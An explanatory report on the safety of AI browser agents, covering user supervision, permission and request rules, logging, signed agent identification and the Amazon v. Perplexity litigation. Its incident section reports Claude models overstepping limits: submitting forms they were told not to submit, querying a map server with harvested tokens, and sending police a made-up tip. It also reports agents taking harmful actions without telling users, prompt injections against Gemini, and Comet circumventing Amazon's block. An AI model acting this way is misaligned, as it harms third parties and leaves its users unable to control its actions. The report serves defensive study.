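A user who catches half the attempts cuts the expected number of harms over 100 tasks from 1 to 0.5, but still has a 39 per cent chance of suffering at least one. At that rate, about 200 watched tasks carry the same risk as 100 unwatched ones. She would have to catch 95 per cent of attempts to lower her chance of harm over 100 tasks to 5 per cent. Supervisors in the experiments managed that only with some of the easier dark patterns, most of which Operator had already avoided without help.

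The formula assumes that tasks are independent and that *p* and *q* stay the same, which is unlikely for a monthly invoice job. If the electricity company's page confuses the agent in March, it will probably do so again in April. At the extreme, suppose one website in 100 always misleads the agent and the others never do. A customer who uses the agent for all 100 tasks on a single site then has a 1 per cent chance that any task will go wrong, instead of 63 per cent, but if one does, they all will. A supervisor who catches the first error can prevent the rest, a benefit the formula leaves out.

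Her attention won't stay constant either. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues checked the AI's work closely at first and stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job, so *q* may be lowest after a long run of successes. *q* also depends on the kind of harm. An attacker will choose an action that looks like part of the task, so people will miss it more often than a clumsy mistake.

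### Errors without an attacker

Agents also do harm when nobody is trying to mislead them. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic published a report on Claude models that had acted without authorisation on other organisations' websites, mostly during internal tests. Several of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* gives the most detailed account.

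Two of the errors involved forms. Testers told Claude Haiku 4.5 to stop before the final submission, but it submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page. An unreleased model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, or the model closed it by accident, the model submitted the real form.

In other cases, the model got around an obstacle. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* describes how Claude Mythos 5, a model with strong hacking skills, tried to identify where a photograph had been taken. It couldn't click the links on a local government's property map as a person would, so it found access tokens that the site sends to visitors' browsers and used them to query the map's server directly. According to Search Engine Journal, Anthropic describes most of the behaviour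 in its report as persistence, meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped.

In the best-known case, Haiku sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved homicide. It had been told to carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and one page was about the homicide. Haiku filled in the tip form, claiming to remember someone who matched the description, although the page described no suspect. It had been told not to log in or share personal information, but its instructions didn't mention submitting forms. The police department says its systems flagged the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators.

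Haiku sent the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic found it 72 days later, on 28 September, while reviewing transcripts of its tests. *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* (Ghaffary, Bloomberg) quotes the company as saying that the cases it had identified "had minimal real-world impact". The police department called the delay unacceptable. Both statements can be right, because the spam filter limited the damage without any action by Anthropic.

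These cases show which errors a watching user could catch, though not how often a household's agent would do such things, because most were tests without a customer's accounts at stake. Someone following Haiku's browser could have seen the false statement appear in the form and perhaps stopped it. She would have had much less chance of catching the property map requests, because they went straight to the server without a click on the page. In its review of more serious hacking incidents, Anthropic described Claude's willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task as "recklessness".

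*SEAM* (2026) tested agents more systematically, on tasks in which a fact in an email or on a website made the requested action harmful. Agents usually reached the page with that fact and often went ahead anyway. In the three sets of results, they took the harmful action and told the user nothing in 76.7, 50.3 and 14.5 per cent of runs. They took it and told the user in no more than 1.6 per cent.

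When the decisive fact was in an email that the task didn't require them to open, agents almost never looked for it, and more than 90 per cent of runs ended in harm. With reasoning switched on, one DeepSeek model opened the email in 48 per cent of runs. It caused harm in 14 per cent of those runs, compared with 88 per cent of the runs in which it left the email unread. A watching user who already knew the fact could have mentioned it. If she had been away, she would almost never have learned from the agent's closing message that anything was wrong.

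### The case for leaving the agent alone

Supporters of background work can accept all this evidence and still argue that watching was never much protection. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, eight of the 12 participants said they wanted to leave the agent running while they did something else. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked. Supporters could say that if users won't watch, a product that relies on them to do so gives them false comfort, and that it would be more honest to design the product on the assumption that nobody is watching.

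Such a design would give the agent a separate browser signed in only to the account it needs. The agent would ask for confirmation only before a serious commitment, and the user might read one question about a payment more carefully than her twentieth question about a click. OpenAI's cloud browser comes close to this design if she signs in to few sites and leaves the confirmations in place. One person interviewed for *Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing* (2025) described a similar approach, using a secondary device to restrict an agent's permissions.

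This is a good argument against relying on supervision in the user's everyday profile, where her inattention leaves all her accounts exposed. The argument is weaker for background work, because isolation doesn't protect the account the agent is using.

Confirmation has a deeper weakness in that the system must recognise an action as serious before it can ask about it, and the most important errors may be the ones it doesn't recognise. Haiku correctly identified that it had to stop before the final submission but was wrong about which page was final. A confirmation request that relied on the same judgement would have come too late. A program outside the model may do better, but somebody has to specify in advance which actions need confirmation.

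A watching user doesn't need such a list. If she asked for an invoice and the agent opens the page for changing bank details, she can object because that isn't what she asked for. She may also know things she didn't think to put in the task, such as that she qualifies for a discount or is about to move house. Once she leaves, the remaining safeguards can act only on what their designers foresaw and what the agent reports. This is the main difference between watched and unwatched automation, even when the model, website and login are the same.

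The value of staying to watch depends on how many errors she would catch. The experiments suggest that attentive people catch roughly half of an agent's errors, with wide variation, and someone answering email beside an open browser window will probably catch fewer. She has little reason to watch an invoice download, which she can check in a few seconds afterwards. Watching makes much more sense when the agent is changing where her refunds go, because the task takes a few minutes and the money may be hard to recover.

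An unnoticed error in a recurring task can also repeat. If the Philadelphia tip had come from a daily job with the same fault, the agent could have sent 72 more tips before anyone found the first. The customer could reduce this risk by watching the first run of a new background task and checking the result in the account itself, then doing the same whenever the website or the agent changes. She would still miss some errors, but mistakes in her instructions are most likely to show during those runs.

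## Limits that work when nobody is watching

The monthly invoice job runs while the electricity customer is out, so any limit on it has to work without her watching. Some limits are ordinary program code, which applies the same rule every time, regardless of the text on a page. Others rely on a model's judgement, which can handle cases that nobody listed in advance but can also be wrong. Most products use both.

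### Permission by website

OpenAI's cloud browser makes its first check when the agent tries to open a new website. The default setting, "Always ask", leaves the decision to the user. "Auto approve" lets ChatGPT decide unless the address seems unsafe, and "Always allow" removes the check. Users can also allow or block individual sites, and OpenAI says these choices override the general setting.

"Always ask" suits the invoice job well, even though the agent has to wait for her at every new site. If she allows the electricity company's site in advance, the agent should rarely need another one, so a request to open a second site means that the company has moved something or the agent has strayed. She comes home to a stalled job, which is better than a finished job that went wrong. A job that compares tariffs across a dozen suppliers would stall repeatedly, and she might switch to "Auto approve".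 ChatGPT would then judge sites by their addresses, so it could approve a respectable forum that contains a hostile comment.

Allowing ChatGPT to use a site doesn't let it make a payment or other serious commitment there without the user's confirmation. The invoice job needs only site access. But that access covers the whole site, including the page for changing bank details, so ChatGPT will ask before changing them only if it recognises the change as serious.

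Some browsers also keep lists of sensitive sites. Chrome asks the user before Gemini opens certain banking or medical sites, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner noted early in 2026 that Anthropic's extension blocked some sensitive sites entirely. These lists work reliably for the sites on them, but an electricity company's site probably isn't listed.

### Origin limits in Chrome

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, December 2025) describes a plan to keep two lists of origins for each session. Gemini may read content from origins on the first list, and may also click and type on those on the second. When the model planning the task proposes a new origin, a separate gating function decides whether the task calls for it. This function doesn't see untrusted web content, so a page can't get onto a list by including text written to persuade the function. The browser enforces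 the lists. For example, if an advertisement's frame comes from an unlisted origin, the browser doesn't send its content to the model.

An address can also carry data out of the browser. For example, a misled agent could write the customer's meter readings into a link and open it. Chrome applies a fixed rule that restricts model-written addresses to known public ones.

Parker says that Google's first version was more limited than this, tracking only the origins where the agent could act, with no separate list of origins it could read. In the University of Washington test a few weeks later, Gemini read frames from other sites, which fits that account. Roesner and Kohlbrenner also found it unclear how Google decides which origins are relevant and how well that decision resists malicious input. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, August 2026) again described an agent confined to relevant origins,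 but didn't mention the two lists or say whether the fuller version had been released.

Even with both lists in place, text on a web page could still misdirect the agent. Suppose the customer asks it to read a forum thread about electricity tariffs and then look up her own tariff. The forum is on the reading list and the electricity company is on the acting list. Text in the thread could steer the agent to the company's bank details form, because the lists control where the agent goes and where data can flow, but not what influences its clicks.

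### A second model that checks each action

Before Chrome performs an action chosen by the planning model, a second Gemini model compares the action with the user's goal and approves or rejects it. Google calls it the User Alignment Critic. It receives a description of the proposed action but not the page's unfiltered text. If the critic rejects the action, the planning model tries a different plan, and after several rejections it can return the task to the user.

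If the task is to download an invoice, the critic should reject a click on "Change bank details" because it is unrelated. A click on "Continue" is harder to judge, because the critic can't read the page to see what the click would do. The critic also needs a clearly defined task, since "sort out my electricity account" might seem to cover new bank details.

Vardanyan objects to guarding one model with another because both read the same hostile page, and an attacker can write text that fools both. His objection applies to Chrome's classifier, which scans every page for prompt injections while the planner works. It is weaker against the critic, which doesn't read the page. An attacker can still aim for an action that looks innocent in a one-line description, roughly as Zenity did by blending its goals with the user's request.

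In the earlier calculation of harm over 100 tasks, the critic replaces the watching user. Unlike the user, it checks every action and doesn't tire. But neither Parker nor Berschadski gives the share of harmful actions it stops, so nobody outside Google can tell whether it does better than an attentive person. Before Google patched the flaws, Zenity got Gemini in Chrome to delete rented servers. The critic was probably already running then, because Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Gemini could type into web pages only after an update in late January 2026.

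### Rules in ordinary code

Vardanyan argues that the model shouldn't make safety decisions. He expects some share of prompt injections to succeed against any model, and considers even 1 per cent unacceptable for an agent with access to email and bank accounts. Better training lowers that share, but a limit that doesn't depend on the model can rule out a kind of harm completely. He has a product to sell, but his argument also draws on a year of running it on real accounts.

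Under his own simple rules, the harness checks the label of a button or link before each click and blocks the click if the label contains a word such as "refund", "delete", "transfer" or "password", unless the user has confirmed. The rules also confine the agent to a few named domains. Those four words would not catch "Change bank details", but they would block a link to the company's refund policy. The labels also come from the page, the part of the system an attacker is most likely to control.

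Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *ceLLMate*, ran into a similar problem when they blocked an agent from navigating directly to a site. The agent searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result. They concluded that rules about clicks are brittle and moved the check to the request the browser sends to the website's server. An agent can reach an order button by many routes, but placing the order sends the same kind of request each time.

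This requires translating requests into actions, so the researchers want each website to publish a list in which one address pattern means "view cart" and another means "place order". The site, or another trusted party, also writes rules that a user can switch on, such as permission to view the cart or to place orders up to a chosen amount. A model picks the smallest set of rules that fits the user's task. Its only inputs are the task and the rules' descriptions, so web pages can't influence the choice. Once the user has confirmed the rules, a browser extension checks every request against them.

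Rules such as the spending cap have to be exact. An agent with permission to check out carts under $50 could check out two carts at $49 each, so Meng and colleagues add a counter that allows one order. The most an agent can spend is then the cap multiplied by the number of orders allowed. If the counter reset on each run of a monthly job, a $50 cap would still allow $600 a year. The extension also needs an up-to-date total. An agent that changes a quantity and orders before the page recalculates could exceed the cap, so the prototype slows down rapid changes.

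The extension added 7.25 to 15 per cent to the time taken, and models chose rules with over 94 per cent accuracy. A wrong choice either breaks the task or leaves the agent with a permission it doesn't need, which the user may not notice when she confirms. If the task is too vague to match any rules, the agent gets no access. The larger burden is writing the lists. Meng and colleagues wrote one by hand for 51 functions of GitLab, a site for software developers. If a list is wrong or omits an action, the agent has the same access it would have without the extension.

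Code that runs in the browser also depends on the browser being secure. The prototype assumes that no malicious extension interferes with it. ITPro's *Flaw in Chrome’s Gemini Live gave attackers access to user cameras* shows why that assumption matters. An extension with only basic permissions could use a flaw in Chrome's Gemini panel to hijack it and reach the user's camera, microphone and private files.

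### Rules about what influenced an action

Meng and colleagues' rules don't depend on why the agent sent a request. If the task allows one order under $50, the agent can still choose a product because of a dishonest review. Zverev and colleagues built a system, SPIDES, that instead starts from what influenced the agent.

In SPIDES, websites label the company's text on their pages as trusted and strangers' comments as untrusted, and they attach a list of permitted readers to private data. Before the model reads a page, the harness replaces untrusted text with a placeholder. The model can request the text, but after that the user has to approve any click on a site that is on her list of trusted sites.

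The invoice job fits this arrangement well because the list of invoices is the company's own text. The agent could probably finish without revealing anything a stranger wrote, and so without asking her anything. The weak point is that SPIDES treats unlabelled text on a trusted site as trusted. If the electricity company displays customers' comments without labelling them, SPIDES treats those as trusted too.

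SPIDES also doesn't stop the agent's own mistakes. If the agent misreads the menu and opens the bank details form, the rule allows the click because no untrusted text influenced it. A rule that permits only invoice requests would block that click. An agent that works alone needs both kinds of rule.

Zverev and colleagues compared defences on 28 linked practice websites, using 56 ordinary tasks, 56 attacks and five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. As a worst case, they let the attacker dictate a model's output whenever the model read hostile text. The attack figures therefore measure how much a completely misled agent could do under each defence, not how often agents are misled. SOPGuard is the origin check that Wang and colleagues proposed, and UCM is another research system.

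| Defence | What it does | Attacks that succeeded | Average approvals per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOPGuard | Asks before data moves to another origin | 53.2 to 73.2 per cent | 0.22 |
| UCM | Hides text that the site marks as written by its users | 4.6 to 6.8 per cent | Never asks |
| SPIDES | Hides untrusted and private text, and asks if either might affect a risky action | None | 1.84 |

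SOPGuard performed much better in Wang and colleagues' own tests. It stopped every forbidden transfer between origins, added 2 to 6 per cent to the running time and did not significantly change how many tasks were completed. The two results are compatible because more than half of the attacks in the later study got past the origin check, for example by making the agent act within a single site.

With SPIDES, the agents completed between 67.1 and 86.1 per cent of ordinary tasks, depending on the model, and always more than with UCM. SPIDES gave the best result with two of the five models, and SOPGuard or no defence gave the best result with the other three. SPIDES did well partly because it hid passwords and phishing messages from the main model, which, as a side effect, prevented some refusals by the AI company's own safety filters.

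So strict rules needn't greatly reduce the number of completed tasks as long as somebody is there to answer questions. An unattended agent has to stop for each of those 1.84 approvals and wait for the user to come back. The study also assumed that the user can always tell a safe request from an unsafe one, which nobody in the experiments on supervision could do.

### Accounts with fewer rights

A website can set a firmer limit on its own server by offering accounts with reduced rights. If the electricity company let a customer add a second user who could only view bills, she could sign the agent in as that user. As with a narrow access token, the server would reject a change of bank details even if a page had misled the agent. The company wouldn't need to know that an agent was involved, whereas it would for the authorisation list in the consent experiment.

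Many household services don't offer such a role, or they define it too broadly. Someone with permission to "manage billing" may be able to change the customer's payment method as well as read invoices. The customer can also lose the protection of a limited role if she signs the agent in with her main account to fix a problem and forgets to sign it out.

Companies that manage their employees' browsers can also limit what agents do. According to Berschadski, Chrome can apply an employee's access limits to her agent, so the agent can't export data that she isn't allowed to export. He suggests using such an agent to collect supplier invoices each month. The control doesn't give the agent fewer rights than the employee, so if a bookkeeper is allowed to change suppliers' details, her agent is too.

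If a site has no view-only role, a browser could imitate one by allowing only requests that fetch pages. In Meng and colleagues' Amazon example, viewing the cart uses this type of request, while changing the cart and placing an order use another. But a strict rule would break sign-in pages and some search forms, which also use the second type. It could also miss some changes, because opening a link on a badly built site may change something.

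### Records, and what she can still undo

A log can't prevent a mistake, but it can help somebody notice one sooner. For each step, it should record the time, the page's address, the button or link the agent clicked, whatever the agent typed or sent (except passwords), the site's response, and the permission that covered the step. For the invoice, the last entry would name the file and the month. For a change of bank details, it would include the new account number, which she would need to reverse the change and report it.

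The browser or the harness should write the log. Vardanyan's agent writes itself a short note after each step, for instance that it clicked "submit" successfully. His harness keeps the last 40 to 50 steps in full and summarises or drops the older ones. This is a sensible way to save money and help the model continue, but the notes are poor evidence because an agent that mistakes a failed step for a successful one will record a success.

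Chrome gives the user two records. A work log in the tab describes each step as the agent takes it, and the browsing history marks pages that the agent opened in the background. The history could show the customer that the agent had visited the bank details form, but not what it entered there. A fuller log would be more useful but more sensitive, since it would contain her address, account number and whatever else the agent handled. She should be able to read the log without asking the agent, and the agent shouldn't be able to edit it.

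Reading a log helps only while she can still undo the action. Suppose she has five days to correct the bank details before a refund goes out, and she reads the log every 30 days. If the change could come at any time between readings, she has a 5 in 30 chance, about 17 per cent, of finding it in time. Reading weekly raises the chance to 5 in 7, or about 71 per cent. A monthly job runs on a known day, so she can do better still by reading the log the next morning. An email from the company whenever her bank details change would work just as well, provided the agent can't get into the mailbox and delete it.

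### The invoice job, permission by permission

The table goes through what a signed-in cloud browser could do in the course of the monthly job.

| Permission | Does the job need it? | How the customer can remove it | If the agent misuses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read and download invoices | Yes | She can't without ending the job | She can't take back details already sent elsewhere |
| Open other websites | Only if the sign-in page or the files are on another site | Allow the sites it needs and leave the rest on "Always ask" | She can't recall anything the agent has typed there |
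| Read her email | No, unless sign-in codes arrive there | Disconnect the email app and block her webmail site | She can't recall a forwarded message or code |
| Pay a bill | No | Delete the saved card and refuse any request for confirmation | She may get a refund |
| Switch tariff | No | Use a view-only account or a rule on requests | She may be able to switch back, perhaps at a cost |
| Change bank details | No | Use a view-only account or a rule on requests | She can correct them until the next refund goes out |
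| Close the account | No | Use a view-only account or a rule on requests | She may have to open a new one |

If she watches the first run, she will see which other sites the job needs. Invoices are often stored on a separate file server or with a billing contractor, and the job would then fail in its first month if the limit allowed only the company's main web address.

With ChatGPT's cloud browser, she can handle the rows for other websites, email and payments herself in a few minutes. The last three rows depend on the electricity company, which would have to offer a view-only user or publish the kind of list that Meng and colleagues propose. Until it does, the agent has those rights every time it runs, and she relies on ChatGPT to stop and ask before using them. If the company will email her each invoice, she can cancel the job and remove every permission in the table.

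## How websites can tell that an agent is acting

The electricity company may not know that its customer has given the invoice job to an agent. How much it can find out depends mainly on where the browser runs and whether the agent's provider has chosen to identify the agent to websites.

### What reaches the server

Each request comes from a network address, where the server sends its reply. The request carries the session cookie and short lines of text called headers. One header, the user-agent string, contains the browser's name and version. Once the page has loaded, the site's scripts can also read the screen size and installed fonts and record how the pointer moves.

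An agent in the customer's own browser changes little of this. *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital rights group filed jointly with Mozilla and others in Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, explains that only the Comet browser on the user's computer contacts Amazon. Perplexity's servers determine the agent's next step but never connect to Amazon's.

A cloud browser looks to a website like a new device in a data centre. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) found in *FP-Agent* that ChatGPT agent always reported 13 processor cores and a single font, Calibri. Arcjet, a security company, notes that abuse often comes from data-centre IP addresses, because anyone can quickly start a new machine in a data centre. A customer's first sign-in from a cloud browser may therefore look as if someone has stolen her password, and the website may ask for an extra code.

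| What the site receives | The customer herself | An agent in her own browser | ChatGPT's remote browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network address | Her home's | Her home's | A data centre's |
| User-agent string | Her browser's | Usually the same | Ordinary Chrome, in a 2025 test |
| Session cookie | Hers | The same one | A separate one for the same account |
| Signature from the provider | None | Usually none | Names ChatGPT |
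| Pointer | Moves continuously | Jumps to each target | Jumps to each target |

### Declared names and published addresses

Any program can put any name in its user-agent string. Srinivasan (2026), in *AI Agents are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement*, points out that a program that copies web pages can call itself Chrome or Google's crawler, and that Amazon objects to Comet presenting itself as ordinary Chrome. An agent may also give a browser's name for an innocent reason. According to Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, an agent built on Chrome's engine may identify itself as Chrome so that pages display properly.

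A provider can also publish the network addresses its agents use. These are harder to fake, but providers often rent machines from a cloud platform that owns the addresses, so a site can't easily tell which tenant is using one. Buying dedicated addresses is expensive, and they may come with a bad reputation from a previous owner. A site can't use a published list to identify an agent that connects from the customer's home.

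### How a signed request works

Web Bot Auth, the method that Meunier and Major describe, replaces the claimed name with one that a site can check. The provider creates a pair of cryptographic keys. It keeps the private key secret and uses it to make signatures, and it publishes the public key at a fixed location on its own website so that anyone can check the signatures.

Suppose the cloud browser requests the customer's list of invoices from the electricity company's site. Before the request leaves, the provider's software writes a short text containing parts of the request, such as the site's name, and the times when the signature takes effect and expires. The software signs this text and adds three headers to the request: the signature, a description of what it covers, and the web address where the provider publishes its keys.

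The electricity company's server fetches the public key from that address or uses a saved copy. It then rebuilds the signed text from the request it received and checks the signature. The check fails if anyone has changed a signed part of the request or used a different key to sign it. An impostor can write ChatGPT's address in the header but can't produce a signature that matches ChatGPT's published key.

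The signature protects only the parts of the request it covers. At a minimum, the draft requires it to cover the site's name, but not the page, so anyone who copied such a minimal signature could reuse it for any page on that site until it expired. Meunier and Major recommend a limit of 24 hours. In the ChatGPT agent request that Willison (2025) recorded in *ChatGPT agent's user-agent*, the signature also covered the page and the type of request, and it expired after an hour.

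The draft doesn't require signers to cover the body of a request, which usually contains what someone has entered in a form. If the agent submits new bank details, a valid signature may therefore not cover the account number. The provider can cover the body by adding a digest, a short code calculated from it, and signing that too.

### What the signature proves

A valid signature shows that someone holding the private key for one of the provider's published keys signed the parts of the request it covers. Meunier and Major state that it doesn't show whether the agent is benign or the request is authorised. Their protocol doesn't authenticate human users or define how a person delegates authority to an agent.

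The electricity company can therefore use the signature to link the request to ChatGPT and the cookie to link it to the customer's account. Neither the signature nor the cookie shows that she asked for this particular action. If a forum thread misdirects the agent to the bank details form, the provider's software will sign that request too. The draft lets an agent add a signed statement of its purpose, but a misled agent could sign a false one.

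All customers of a provider may also share its identity. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, reports that a site can now use a Hashed User ID, a scrambled identifier, to act against one abusive account behind a shared agent without blocking everyone else. This identifier would add little on the electricity company's account pages, where the cookie already identifies the customer. If every site received the same identifier, it could help them track her on public pages. Giving each site a different identifier would reduce that risk.

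### OpenAI's allowlisting instructions

Many websites use a company such as Cloudflare or Akamai to filter visitors before they reach the server. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* explains how site operators can let ChatGPT's signed requests through these filters. Akamai, Cloudflare, HUMAN and Vercel all check the signatures automatically. Operators using Vercel don't need to change anything, while those using the other three select ChatGPT's entry and allow it.

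Other sites can check signatures themselves, though small mistakes in rebuilding the signed text will make genuine requests fail. Engineers at the ticket seller SeatGeek list several such mistakes, including adding a second pair of quotation marks around the signer's address. OpenAI also warns operators that intermediate servers must not remove the three headers.

The filters still list the cloud browser under the names of OpenAI's older products, ChatGPT agent and Operator. Site operators who allowed the older agent may therefore have admitted the cloud browser without deciding to. According to the launch version of the instructions, the cloud browser couldn't sign in or make payments, so a site that relied on this could have admitted a more capable agent than it expected once OpenAI allowed sign-ins. A site can identify the provider from the signature, but not what the agent can currently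 do.

### An unfinished standard

In September 2026 Web Bot Auth was a working-group draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards. It builds on a general method for signing web requests that the IETF published in February 2024. The draft expires on 5 March 2027 unless the group replaces it. *web-bot-auth*, an explainer on a personal blog, gives April 2026 as the target for submitting the specifications, so the group seems to be behind schedule.

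Companies are adopting signed requests unevenly. Search Engine Journal's *Google Testing Web Bot Auth To Verify AI Agent Requests* reported in May that Google signed only some of its agents' requests and told sites to keep relying mainly on network addresses and user-agent strings. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reported that Meta began signing some requests from its Muse agent around 12 October, but that few of the agent's requests were signed by the end of the month.

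Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria list Atlas and Comet among the agents that didn't sign their requests. OpenAI signed requests from the remote browser it ran itself, but not from Atlas, which runs on users' computers. One reason may be that a private key shared by millions of computers wouldn't stay secret. Giving each computer its own key would avoid this, but sites could then use the key to recognise that computer.

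A site learns nothing about a visitor from a missing signature, because most requests from people and programs are unsigned.

### Recognising an agent by how it behaves

Sites can also look for agents that don't announce themselves. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria compared seven agents with 56 students on a test website where both groups booked flights, shopped and posted in a forum. The students moved the pointer continuously, while the agents' pointers jumped to each target. Claude's extension normally filled in text boxes without pressing any keys.

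A program trained on these differences and on details of the browser identified every agent and separated them all from the students. It did worse when the researchers trained it on two tasks and tested it on the third, scoring between 0.63 and 0.80 on behaviour alone and between 0.93 and 0.97 with the browser details added, where 1 is perfect. It needed about a minute of activity to reach its best results, which is long enough for an agent to download an invoice.

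Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) also report perfect identification of six agents on their own test site in *Whose Agent Are You?*. Their program used both the agents' behaviour and the way each agent opened its connections to the server. After only three requests, though, it scored just above 0.6 on the same scale.

Ordinary websites may be much worse at detecting agents. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria switched on Cloudflare's free controls against AI bots, and six of the seven agents still completed their tasks. The controls fully blocked only Manus, which probably identified itself. The researchers didn't test Cloudflare's paid service.

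Even an accurate detector can stop many people if agents are rare. In a hypothetical example, agents make 2 per cent of visits, and a detector catches all of them but also flags 1 per cent of human visits. Out of 10,000 visits, it would flag 200 by agents and 98 by people, so about a third of the flagged visits would be human. The people at risk include those who dictate text or use only a keyboard, who may resemble an agent more than the students did.

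The customer may also sign in and read her bill before handing the page to an agent. In the FP-Agent experiment, either an agent or a person did the whole task, so the results don't show how well a website could detect a handover partway through.

### What a site can do once it knows

According to Akamai's *Redefine Trust with Web Bot Authentication*, a website can allow, challenge, delay or block a verified agent. Blocking is the least selective option, because it stops everything the agent would do on the site, including downloading an invoice. OpenAI tells users that each website decides whether to admit OpenAI's cloud browser, and suggests opening a blocked page in their own browser.

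The electricity company could instead let agents that sign their requests read invoices but not change bank details or close the account. The customer would then get the view-only access that she can't set up herself. In a similar example from Arcjet, an agent may read a site's documentation but not sign up for an account. Such limits depend on the agent identifying itself, so they wouldn't stop an unsigned agent in her everyday browser.

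For the few most serious actions, the company could ask everyone to authenticate again. This is the better protection because it works whether or not the site has recognised an agent. It helps most if customers have to approve the action with a passkey on their phone, because their agent may be able to read an emailed code.

The company could also record who signed each action. It could then end a session when the customer has been inactive for too long, even if her agent is still clicking.

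### A purchase that nobody remembers making

Suppose the electricity company also sells thermostats, and a customer finds one on her bill that she says she didn't order. She may have forgotten ordering it, or her agent may have misunderstood a request or followed instructions on a hostile page. If the agent worked in her own browser, the order came from her home IP address with her usual cookie in all three cases, so the company can't use either to tell which one happened.

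The company could easily choose the wrong remedy. If it assumes that a thief broke into the customer's account, it may reset her password, which does nothing about an agent that misread her instructions. If it assumes that she placed the order herself, it may refuse to investigate. A dishonest customer could also blame an agent for a purchase she regrets, and the company would have little evidence against her.

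A signed request would show that the disputed thermostat order came through ChatGPT's cloud browser. The customer could then check the conversation for the task she gave and any confirmation. But a thief using her ChatGPT login would produce the same signature, so these records can help narrow the dispute but can't establish who ordered the thermostat or who should pay.

### The case for and against disclosure

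Website operators have good reasons to want agents to identify themselves. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) reports that machines send 57.4 per cent of web requests, and operators have to separate useful visitors from impostors and from traffic that overloads their sites. Cloudflare argues that websites bear the consequences of nearly all the problems agents cause. The company sells tools for managing bots, so it benefits if operators agree, but a site that can't identify an agent does have fewer ways to protect its customers.

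Some sites also want to control what customers see on the way to a purchase, which Srinivasan calls "experiential control". An agent that goes straight to the invoice skips the offer of a new tariff. This is a much weaker reason to refuse an agent, because the customer can ignore the offer herself.

On the users' side, EFF argues that companies such as Amazon shouldn't have "veto power" over how people use public information on their websites. A company could use that power to shut out tools that compete with its own, and Amazon has its own shopping assistant. The argument is strongest for public pages and gives less support to hiding an agent inside a private account, where the agent could move money by mistake.

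Disclosure also makes it easier to deceive an agent. *A Whole New World* (2025) describes how a site that recognises an agent can show it a different page from the one people see. If the customer later opened the page to check what had misled her agent, she might find nothing wrong.

Hiding that an agent is acting also reduces privacy, because it encourages sites to study everyone's behaviour. The FP-Agent program used 418 browser features and 50 behavioural features. Kang and colleagues cite research in which users lost 78 to 85 per cent of their anonymity through their browsing behaviour within the first minute of a session. A signature that identifies only the provider reveals far less, and on the electricity company's account pages the customer has already identified herself by signing in.

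Agents should identify their provider when they act in a signed-in account, and sites should use this to restrict serious actions without refusing the whole task. If a site blocks every agent that identifies itself, customers have a reason to use their everyday browser with an agent that doesn't. The site then can't tell that an agent is acting, and the customers' other accounts are exposed to the agent too.

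## Who is accessing the site in law

When a website refuses an AI agent that an account holder wants to use, the website and the account holder may disagree about whose permission counts. The leading American case is *Amazon v. Perplexity*, which concerns the AI assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser. In March 2026 a trial judge held that a customer's permission probably wasn't enough. An appeals court lifted the judge's order in August without deciding that point, because it concluded that the customer, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's site.

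### Amazon's objections to Comet

Perplexity's Comet browser runs on the user's own computer, and its assistant can shop through the user's signed-in Amazon account. Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products had no permission to use the store, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. Perplexity declined to give the assistant a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block it.

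PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* summarises Amazon's account of what followed. On 19 August 2025 Amazon put up a technical barrier to keep the assistant out of customers' accounts, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got past it. Amazon complained to Perplexity's chief executive twice in September. No trial has tested these allegations.

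In a cease-and-desist letter on 31 October, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of deliberately avoiding identification and of putting customers' data at risk. It cited terms of use that gave Perplexity broad rights to collect passwords, payment methods and shopping histories. Its commercial complaint was that Comet didn't let customers add an item to an existing delivery. According to Insurance Journal (2025), Perplexity said that users' credentials stayed on their own devices and that Amazon was "more interested in serving you ads".

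Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. The CFAA allows both criminal prosecutions and private lawsuits. Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without or beyond its authorisation and obtained information, and that this caused at least $5,000 in damage.

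### The March injunction

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that a court can issue before trial if the claimant is likely to win. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), the central question was whether the user's consent was enough or the website operator's terms prevailed. Chesney found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as quoted in MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon*. On that view, the electricity company could forbid an agent to fetch an invoice even though the customer had asked it to.

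Amazon had less trouble showing the other elements of its claim. eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* reports the judge's finding that Comet sent private account information to Perplexity's servers. Amazon had also spent well over $5,000 responding to Comet, including the cost of employees' time building tools to detect and block it.

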